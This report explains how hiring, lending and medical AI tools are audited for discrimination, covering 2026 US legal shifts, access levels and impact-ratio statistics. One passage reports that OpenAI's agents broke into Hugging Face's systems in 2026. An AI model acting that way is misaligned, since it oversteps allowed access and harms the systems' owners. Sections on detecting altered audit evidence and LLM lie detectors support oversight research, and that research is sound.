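Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that industry heavily criticized the law and that its starting date was delayed from February to June 30, 2026. According to LawFuel, Elon Musk's xAI later challenged the law in federal court, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it takes effect on January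 1, 2027 unless xAI's case delays it.

Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It drops the annual impact assessment and the duty to prevent discrimination. Deployers must instead give clear notice before using the tool, keep records for three years and explain decisions in plain language, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. They must also let people correct their data and obtain meaningful human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

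These rights would help an applicant whose file lists the wrong qualifications. They are less useful against a tool that reads every file correctly and still rejects far more women than men, because each applicant sees only one decision and no one has to compare rejection rates by sex. The attorney general might find the disparity in the records, but would need a reason to examine them first.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

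Title VII does not require audits, but the threat of a disparate-impact claim has given American employers a reason to test their tools. The federal government began cutting back its own enforcement in April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC has since stopped investigating such claims.

The government mainly argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers into the discrimination the doctrine is supposed to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results for fear of such a claim, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that doing so was unlawful discrimination. The government also argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than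 another, so officials can pursue nearly any employer they choose.

The June 2026 opinion would make claims much harder to win. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and it rejects the EEOC's rules for validation studies, which employers use to show that a test predicts performance. By its count, an employer must document up to 34 "essential" items for one such study. Under the opinion, the employer also wins if the cost or effectiveness of a less discriminatory alternative is reasonably debatable.

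On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, which the FTC will continue to pursue. The FTC also gave up its 2022 position that discrimination can be an "unfair" practice under general consumer law. The statement criticises auditors' practice of guessing borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, and lists the four-fifths rule, which auditors also use, among "suspect methodologies". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already removed disparate impact from its credit rules in April.

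Supporters of the doctrine, such as former FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, answer that direct evidence of racist intent is hard to uncover and that disparate-impact analysis can reveal hidden discrimination. The FTC's statement quotes Chopra and replies that judges are experienced at recognizing false excuses. That experience is less reassuring when a model makes the selection, because its developers may not know that it relies on a proxy for race and may have no false excuse for a judge to recognize.

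The Office of Legal Counsel's reading is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the employer lost despite its good intentions. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The office argues that courts must read the statute narrowly to keep it constitutional, and the courts may accept or reject that argument.

California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict anti-discrimination rules that still bind lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* (2026), which also predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would sue over the federal credit rule.

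### What states and private plaintiffs can still enforce

Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. They must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but they can no longer expect it to investigate. They therefore have to find their own lawyers and statisticians and obtain the employer's records through the court. The June opinion does not address age discrimination, which matters for cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*. It also accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. Patients have fewer options because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

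States can enforce their own laws, and the FTC acknowledges that its statement does not override them. The FTC adds that complying with a state law will not necessarily protect a company from federal action.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops may learn of a problem only when an applicant sues. If it tests, finds a racial gap and changes the tool to narrow it, the Office of Legal Counsel may regard the change as intentional discrimination, even if the new tool ignores race. Yet an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can lose under Title VII. In *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, the law firm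 Arnall Golden Gregory advises employers to keep documenting why their screening practices are necessary for the business.

| Type of duty | Law | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | In force |
| Independent audit | EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms | In force |
| Outside check before sale | EU AI Act, medical devices | Vendor, through a notified body | From August 2, 2028; exemption proposed |
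| Self-assessment before sale | EU AI Act, hiring and credit tools | Vendor | From December 2, 2027 |
| Self-assessment before use | EU AI Act, fundamental rights | Lenders, public bodies and providers of public services | From December 2, 2027 |
| Self-assessment before use | GDPR | Company that decides how the data are used | In force |
| Notice, explanation and human review | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Deployer | From January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it |
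| No audit, but liability for disparate impact | Title VII | Employer | Private claims continue; EEOC investigations have stopped |

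## Setting the scope and getting access to the system

Before testing a hiring, lending or medical tool, the auditor has to settle what to examine and get the company to provide it. These decisions can determine the audit's result. A law that requires an audit may set some of them, but most hired auditors negotiate them with the client.

### The stages of an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before it launches a product. The researchers, most of them at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and they describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Their procedure has five stages. A retailer's audit team examining a new CV-ranking tool would go through them like this:

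1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the tool is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet. They look at how similar tools have failed elsewhere, but hardly touch the tool itself.
2. Mapping: they find out who built, configured and uses the tool, interview these people, and trace how an application passes through it. They also start a list of everything that could go wrong, as aircraft engineers do.
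3. Collecting documents: they check that the expected records exist. These include a "model card", which summarises what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a "datasheet", which explains where the training data came from.
4. Testing: they run the tool on ordinary and deliberately awkward applications, concentrating on the failures that matter most, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
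5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree a plan with the engineers for fixing the faults. Managers then decide whether to launch the tool, change it or abandon it, and follow-up consists of carrying out the plan.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented projects. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit leads the company to retrain the model on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional. The second is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. After this audit, the company might cancel the project. The examples show how the stages fit together, but because they are invented, they can't show whether auditors who follow the stages catch more faults.

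Few auditors follow a standard procedure. In a 2022 study, Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 auditors and found that 62% used existing software tools, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Outside auditors can work through the same stages, but they need the company's help with mapping and collecting documents.

### Choosing what to examine

An auditor can examine a model alone or the whole process that leads to a decision. Suppose a tool gives a passing score to 500 of the 1,000 men who apply for a job and 480 of the 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.96, so an audit of the passing scores would find hardly any gap. But if recruiters read only the 100 highest-ranked applications, and 70 of those come from men, then 7% of the men and 3% of the women have their applications read. The impact ratio for that step is 0.43. Both figures are correct, but an employer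 who wants a reassuring report has a reason to limit the audit to the passing scores.

The settings matter for the same reason. A vendor might test its tool with a default pass mark of 3 out of 5, while an employer with too many applicants raises the mark to 4.5. The vendor's audit is then weak evidence of who gets an interview at that company. A vendor with thousands of customers can't realistically test every configuration, so the employer has to check its own.

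The choice of groups can also hide a problem. A hiring tool might screen 100 white men, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 Black women. If it advances 30 white men, 70 Black men, 70 white women and 30 Black women, it advances half of each sex and half of each race. An auditor who checks sex and race separately will find no gap. However, auditors can compare only the groups they can identify, and many companies have no record of applicants' race or disability.

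The auditor must also decide which harms count. A hospital model that flags patients for extra care can miss a sick patient or flag a healthy one, who then gets a call from a nurse. An auditor who reports only the overall share of correct predictions treats these mistakes as equally bad. Raji and colleagues argue that the choice of which kind of error to reduce depends on values, which the organisation must state first.

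The auditor then needs a criterion. Raji and colleagues use the company's own published AI principles because the industry has no universal standard, though they acknowledge that critics call such principles vague. They also don't specify how close two groups' results must be to be acceptable.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a lender's model treats two groups alike, and decides in advance how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. As in court, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the model is fair, it will usually pass when the lender supplies very little data. The lender has a reason to supply more data if the auditor instead presumes that the model is unfair.

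An auditor should ask whether a tool works before asking whether it is fair. A program that picked job applicants at random would pass a test of selection rates, because it would select from every group at about the same rate, but it would be useless to the employer and arbitrary for the applicants. Kim and colleagues therefore begin their procedure by asking what problem the AI system is meant to solve and whether it improves on the existing method. For example, an auditor might compare a hiring tool with recruiters who read the applications themselves.

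### Evidence to request

Kim and colleagues ask for the data, the source code, the models and any documentation from every stage of a system's life. Verma and colleagues add that logs show how people actually use a system, which documents written during development cannot. For a hiring, lending or medical tool, the auditor's list might look like this:

| Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Version number and history of changes | Whether the auditor is testing the model now in use, and whether an update makes earlier test results obsolete |
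| Training data, with sources and dates | Which people the data leave out, and what the model learned to predict. A model trained on past hires may learn whom managers liked, not who did the job well |
| List of inputs | Possible proxies, such as a postcode or a gap in employment |
| Thresholds and settings | Who would have passed with a different cutoff, and whether the deployer changed the vendor's defaults |
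| Decision logs | The real selection rates, and how often staff departed from the score |
| Later outcomes | Whether people with good scores did the job well or repaid the loan, and whether patients with low scores fell ill |
| Complaints and appeals | Failures that leave no trace in the scores, such as software that can't read a foreign qualification |
| Staff instructions and interviews | Whether a score that is officially advisory decides the matter in practice |
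| Earlier tests and internal reviews | Faults the company already knew about, and whether it fixed them |

These items are most useful together. A manager may say that recruiters read every application, as the written policy requires, but the logs may show that nobody opened the lower-ranked ones.

In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), auditors said companies often withheld or only partly disclosed how they had sampled their data, where it came from, which version of the model they had tested and why they had made particular design choices. Sometimes the records don't exist, as Schiff and colleagues' interviewees also found. Internal auditors can make a product team write the missing documents, but an outside auditor usually has to report that they are missing.

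An audit can also easily leave out the people affected by a system's decisions. In their two trials, Kim and colleagues interviewed four people for the document-tagging tool and seven for the housing tool, all of whom ran, built or used the systems.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. For a bank's credit model, they would work as follows:

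- With black-box access, the auditor submits loan applications and sees the model's answers.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of what happens inside, such as the raw score behind each yes or no.
- With white-box access, the auditor sees the whole model, including its weights, the learned numbers that turn an application into a score. The auditor can also retrain the model to see how it changes.
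- With what the researchers call outside-the-box access, the auditor sees information about how the bank developed and uses the model, such as its training data, code, documents and internal test results.

An auditor may have one kind without another. A bank might hand over all its documents but refuse to let anyone query the model.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. A model's answers are direct evidence of what it does, while its code and training data only suggest how it is likely to behave. Auditors can run the same test on several vendors' products and repeat it after an update, at relatively low cost. They can also test a tool with invented applicants before the company uses it on real ones. But Cen and Alur accept that the answers can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

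Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. The auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may miss failures that nobody thought to look for. If a tool has several parts, such as a filter that rejects some applications before a model scores the rest, the auditor can't test them separately. A model may also pass a simple test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. Casper and colleagues write mainly about large general-purpose models, which accept almost any text. An auditor can test the range of possible inputs more thoroughly in a credit model with 20 numerical inputs.

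The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur also want auditors to have more access when black-box tests aren't enough to answer the question.

Source code alone may not show an auditor how a system makes decisions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (November 2026) found that the platform's published code left out the model that ranks posts, its inputs and its learned weights, so outsiders couldn't work out how the system scored posts. An auditor who received a bank's software without the weights of its credit model would have the same problem.

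### Why companies refuse, and possible compromises

Companies give three main reasons for limiting access. The first is to protect trade secrets, since a vendor's model may be its most valuable asset. Some laws let companies withhold trade secrets. According to Cen and Alur, California's privacy law requires certain businesses to submit risk assessments but doesn't make them reveal trade secrets.

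Privacy is another reason, because training data and decision logs contain records of real applicants, borrowers and patients. The third is security. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that people can use even ordinary query access to copy a model or extract some of its training data. Someone who knew exactly how a lender detects fraud could also evade detection.

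These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who has signed a contract. *A Code-Level Audit of X* also points out that outsiders can't judge whether secrecy or security justifies a particular omission. Companies also have an interest in the answer. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

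One compromise is a secure room, or "clean room", where the auditor can run tests on the real model but can't take it away. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that auditors who review policies read them on the company's ordinary systems, while technical auditors examine model weights on computers with no outside network connection and no way to export data. The proposal draws on the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential information about the banks it supervises. Brundage and colleagues also recommend secure environments, where auditors could query a system and simulate realistic use of it. Both papers deal with developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, but a hospital could use a similar room to protect patient records.

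Confidentiality terms are simpler to arrange, though they can give the company control over what the public learns. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, and the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Auditors working on site can therefore have less access to a model than an ordinary customer has.

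Cryptographic proofs might reduce the need for trust. The company would first publish a digital fingerprint of its model, which would commit it to that exact version without revealing how the model works. It would then supply a mathematical proof with each answer, so the auditor could check that the fingerprinted model had produced the answer. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal along these lines, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. Such proofs would stop a company from substituting a better model during the audit. But the auditor would still need other evidence that the company uses the same model on real applicants, and that its staff follow the score.

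If a company refuses all of these, the auditor can still report the refusal. One of the four overall grades in Kim and colleagues' report template is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Giving that grade is better than testing whatever the company offers and reporting that no problems came up.

### How much access an auditor needs to measure a gap

The debate over access has mostly relied on argument, but in November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published experiments on how much an auditor gains from more access, data or computing power.

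The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that answer yes or no, on artificial data. Each classifier received five inputs, including which of two groups the person belonged to. The researchers trained some classifiers to have a wide gap between the two groups' rates of yes answers and others to have a narrow one. For example, a model that approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other has a gap of 0.20.

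A second neural network played the auditor. It learned to estimate the gap by practising on 1,155 of the classifiers, and the researchers then tested it on 253 that it had not seen. They varied three things:

- For data, the auditor could make 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries per estimate, half of them from each group.
- For computing power, the auditor network had between about 500 and 200,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns with.
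- For access, the auditor saw only the yes or no, then also the raw score, and then each of the classifier's three internal layers in turn.

They ran each of the 100 combinations 64 times and measured how far the auditor's estimates were from the true gaps, on average.

| What the auditor gained | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|
| More queries (with 10,000 parameters or more) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
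| More computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| More access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |

For a model with a true gap of 0.20, reducing the error by 0.10 could turn a poor estimate into a useful one, while a reduction of 0.01 would rarely change the conclusion. Extra access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the auditor had 4 or 10 queries. With 100 queries and a large network, the auditor was already quite accurate from the yes and no answers alone.

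The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the necessary information and the auditor mainly needs more of them. An auditor who only counted approvals in four queries, two from each group, could only find approval rates of 0%, 50% or 100% for each group.

This gives auditors something to negotiate with. If a vendor won't reveal the inside of its hiring tool, an auditor who only wants to compare selection rates can ask for thousands of test queries instead. The result also supports Cen and Alur's case for black-box access as a minimum, at least for this kind of question. (Cen is an author of both papers.)

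### Detecting altered evidence

A company can alter the evidence it gives an auditor so that an unfair model looks fair. This is a particular risk when the company runs the tests itself and sends the auditor the answers.

Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers to study how well an auditor could detect this. The auditor network received the model's real answer to a query in half of the test cases and the model's answer to a different query in the other half. They scored the network by how often it would pick out the altered answer when given one altered and one honest answer. Random guessing would score 0.50.

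An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its network was. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while a larger network rarely helped.

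Access was therefore decisive here, although it had made little difference to measuring the gap. A false yes or no looks just like a real one, but a full set of internal values is harder to invent because it must fit both the answer and the application that supposedly produced it. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains details of the application that later layers have lost.

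Even with full access, the average gains add up to a score of about 0.69, so the auditor would still choose wrongly in roughly three pairs out of ten. That average includes very weak auditors, some with only one query per model, and better-equipped auditors scored higher.

In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when large language models were lying. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other types. For some of these, more access made the results worse. The researchers did not test whether detectors of altered audit evidence fail in the same way, but an auditor would be unwise to assume that a company will alter evidence in a familiar way.

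The experiments on fairness gaps and altered answers used small models and artificial data, whereas a commercial hiring tool may read whole CVs and its users may change the settings every month. The auditor network also learned from many examples labelled as honest or altered, which a real auditor would not have. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that access matters more for catching deception than for measuring a gap.

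An auditor can reduce the risk without a special detector by running the queries personally, in a secure room if necessary, and comparing the answers with the logs of real decisions. Keeping some test cases secret also helps. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know an auditor's tests can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. But Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees said companies often make auditors explain what they are looking for before granting access.

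### Where auditors lack tools

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed auditors and also collected 390 audit tools, which they sorted by the audit step each one supports. They define "tool" broadly enough to include checklists and statements of principle. Some tools fall into more than one category.

| Step | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards and managing documents | 184 |
| Measuring a model's performance, fairness or explainability | 116 |
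| Finding systems to audit and harms to look for | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Giving auditors controlled access to models or data | 12 |
| Communicating the findings | 2 |

The many tools for setting standards help less than their number suggests, because 75 of them are statements of principle or similar documents. Some of the auditors found the available guidance too vague to apply, and others complained that it dealt too narrowly with fairness. Tools for measuring performance often don't address whether a product works. Only two of the 390 tools were specifically for qualitative analysis, such as interpreting interviews.

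Companies built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access, and they decide what those tools let an auditor see. Auditors who collect data independently avoid this problem, but the programs they use to gather data from websites often break and need constant repair. In the United States, auditors also worry that breaking a website's terms of service could lead to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. One journalist still preferred to work from outside because a company can steer what an invited auditor sees, and because the system's outputs are what affect people.

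Once auditors get the data, they often still have to clean and organise it. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help them do this, and a government auditor told the researchers that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and how they fit together. A lender, for example, might keep applications, credit scores and repayments in separate databases with different customer numbers, which the auditor would have to match. The researchers finished collecting tools in September 2023 and searched mostly in English, so newer or non-English tools may help fill this gap.

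## Measuring differences in outcomes between groups

Once an auditor has records of who applied and who was accepted, the simplest check is to compare acceptance rates between groups. The result depends heavily on whom the auditor counts, and a measure that suits a hiring tool can be misleading in a hospital.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 38 of the women. The auditor calculates:

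- the selection rate for men: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50
- the selection rate for women: 38 ÷ 100 = 0.38
- the impact ratio for women: 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76

Here the ratio is below 0.8, which is a sign of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced two more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have passed. With more than two groups, the auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group.

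The auditor also has to check that being "selected" is a good outcome for the person. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that flags suspected plagiarism in job tests. Suppose such a tool flags 10% of men and 5% of women. If being flagged counts as being selected, the formula gives women a ratio of 0.5, although men are worse off. If the auditor instead counts the people who were not flagged, the rates are 90% for men and 95% for women, and the ratio for men is 0.95. The tool then passes easily, even though it flags men twice as often as women. The four-fifths rule is therefore easier for a tool to pass when it rejects few people than when it selects few.

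The rule can also miss a gap that builds up over several stages. If an employer uses three tools in a row and each has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women, all three pass. Over the whole process the ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61.

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC plans to rescind. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Gerchick and colleagues stress that it is not the legal standard for discrimination. They cite several critics, including Watkins and Chen, whose 2024 paper is called *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*.

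The EEOC projected in its agenda that the rescission would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has issued a rule that removes references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios without the guidelines. New York City's Local Law 144 requires the calculation but sets no pass mark.

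### Testing whether a gap could be chance

A tool that treats men and women alike will still advance slightly more of one group by luck. The two-sample z-test compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce. For the 50 men and 38 women, it works like this:

1. Combine the groups. The tool advanced 88 of 200 people, a pooled rate of 0.44.
2. Calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap: √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.070.
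3. Divide the observed gap by the standard error: 0.12 ÷ 0.070 = 1.7.

In general, with selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and pooled rate p:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The z of 1.7 in the example falls short. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the standard error shrinks to 0.022 and z rises to 5.4, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

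A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the tool is fair. With 100 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a gap of about 2 percentage points favouring women to one of about 26 points favouring men. The next table shows how large a gap must be before the test detects it, if the tool advances half of the men.

| Men and women applying (each) | Most women the tool can advance if the gap is to be significant | Impact ratio |
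|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 456 | 0.91 |

The z-test and the four-fifths rule can therefore disagree. A ratio of 0.76 with 100 applicants in each group fails the four-fifths rule but is not statistically significant, while a ratio of 0.9 with 1,000 in each group passes the rule but is significant. In very large samples, even trivial gaps become significant. For example, if a tool advances 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5.

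*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows EEOC guidance and counts a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the z-score is at least 1.96. This screens out flukes and trivial gaps, but it makes adverse impact very hard to find at a small employer. Auditors tell readers more by reporting the ratio, the number of people and the range of gaps consistent with the data than by reporting only a pass or a fail.

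### How pooling hides a gap

Vendors often have data from many jobs, and combining them gives the auditor a larger sample. It can also hide what happens in each job. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, for white applicants |
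| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, for Black applicants |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled figures show no gap, but each job has a gap that fails the four-fifths rule and is statistically significant (z is about 3 in both). A Black applicant turned down for a finance job does not benefit from the tool favoring Black applicants for warehouse jobs. Averaging the two gaps would also give zero, because they are 20 points in opposite directions.

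Bommasani and colleagues point out that a tool could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still look balanced when the two jobs are combined. They argue that US guidelines, which assess each job separately, were designed to judge a single employer, so an auditor who merges a vendor's data from many employers is applying them wrongly or at least incompletely. In their study of the vendor pymetrics, every racial group's pooled ratio was above 0.8, but some individual jobs showed adverse impact.

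Pooling can also create a gap where no job has one. Suppose a screening tool advances 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with equal rates for men and women in each. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women apply for the second, the tool advances 68 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women. The pooled ratio is 0.47, entirely because women applied more often for the job with the lower rate. An employer might still want to know why they did, but the tool did not cause the gap.

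A drawback of analyzing jobs separately is that each comparison includes fewer people. If several jobs use the same model, the same cutoff and similar applicants, an auditor can reasonably combine them, provided that the report also shows each job's figures.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and some employers don't ask. Auditors usually leave these people out, which assumes they resemble the applicants whose race and sex are known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the excluded people could change the result.

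Suppose a tool advances 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group, a selection rate of 0.45. The most-selected group's rate is 0.50, so the impact ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. To find the limits, the auditor imagines that all 100 belong to the group in question:

- If the tool rejected all of them, the rate is 90 ÷ (200 + 100) = 0.30, and the impact ratio is 0.60.
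- If it advanced all of them, the rate is (90 + 100) ÷ (200 + 100) = 0.63, and the impact ratio is 1.27.

With x unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between selected ÷ (known + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (known + x). Because of the missing data, there could be a serious gap even though the reported ratio is 0.9.

This is an extreme assumption. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and they can't all belong to every group, but the auditor repeats the calculation for each group as if they did. The calculation also keeps the comparison group's rate at 0.50, although some of the unknown applicants probably belong to that group and would change its rate. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold and present the limits as a demonstration.

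They also tried assuming that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up 40% of known applicants, the auditor would assign it 40 of the 100 unknown people, and the ratio would lie between 0.75 and 1.08. For the New York audits they studied, this assumption cut the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 from 70% to 28%. But this milder assumption may also be wrong, for example if applicants who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race.

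An auditor with the company's logs can do better, because they include the tool's results for the applicants whose race is unknown. Suppose the logs show that the tool advanced 45 of these 100 applicants and rejected 55. At worst, the group includes all 55 rejected applicants and none of the others, which gives a rate of 90 ÷ 255 and a ratio of 0.71. At best, it includes only the 45 who advanced, which gives a ratio of 1.10. Both ratios still hold the comparison rate at 0.50. Some auditors instead infer race from names and addresses, but this method, which is more common in lending, introduces its own errors.

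### Tools that give scores

Many tools give a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. The auditor then divides the shares to get an impact ratio, as before.

Auditors can use this measure for any scoring tool, even if they don't know how employers use the tool. But few employers with hundreds of applicants interview half of them. In the invented example below, men and women have the same median score, but men's scores are more spread out.

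| Cutoff | Men above it | Women above it | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 90% | 0.89, for men |
| 50 (median) | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70 | 20% | 10% | 0.50, for women |
| 80 | 10% | 3% | 0.30, for women |

An audit that compares the groups at the median would find no difference, but an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 would interview more than three times as many men as women if equal numbers applied. An audit can also overstate the difference. If a tool has a wide gap at the median but the employer rejects only the lowest-scoring 2%, nearly everyone in both groups passes.

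Customers of the same vendor can also use scores differently. Bommasani and colleagues counted a pymetrics score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the company itself did when publishing results. Some of its clients divided the recommended applicants into two levels, and others used five bands. An auditor who knows the cutoff has little reason to use the median score instead. If the cutoff is unknown, the auditor should calculate the ratio at several possible values.

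### Small groups and many comparisons

If 10 men and 5 women apply and a tool advances 5 men and 2 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. If the tool advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.4, and if it advanced one more, women would have the higher selection rate. A sample this small can't support a conclusion about the tool, because one person can change the result so much.

Auditors often deal with this by leaving out small groups. Local Law 144 lets them omit impact ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Bommasani and colleagues, citing EEOC guidance, analysed only jobs with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. A group's percentage of the data is a poor guide to reliability, because 2% of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, plenty for a z-test, while 3% of 200 applicants is only six.

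The problem gets worse when an auditor looks at combinations such as Black women or Asian men. Seven racial categories and two sexes make 14 groups. Adding three age bands makes 42, and an employer with 1,000 applicants would have an average of about 24 per group.

In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small combined groups and overlook real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes choosing the method by group size. For large groups, the auditor uses a Wald test, which, like the z-test, divides a gap by its standard error. For small groups, the auditor uses Bayesian inference, which combines a starting assumption about plausible selection rates with the few results available to produce a range of likely gaps. The method also gives the smallest gap the auditor could detect in a group of a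 given size, so an auditor who finds no gap in a group of 12 people can report that the test could have detected only a very large one.

The more groups or jobs an auditor tests, the more gaps are likely to appear by chance. If a tool treats everyone alike, about five of every 100 jobs tested will have a z beyond 1.96. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. It uses each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. (A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.) The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises down the list. With ten tests, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 0.050.

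Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, and the other five are all above 0.2. Without a correction, all five small values would count as significant. With the correction, only the first three do, because 0.030 exceeds its limit of 0.020 and 0.041 exceeds its limit of 0.025. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the gaps the auditor reports.

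In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the share of jobs showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. It suits a researcher who searches hundreds of jobs for problems, but an applicant who sues over one job makes only one comparison and so doesn't need it. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

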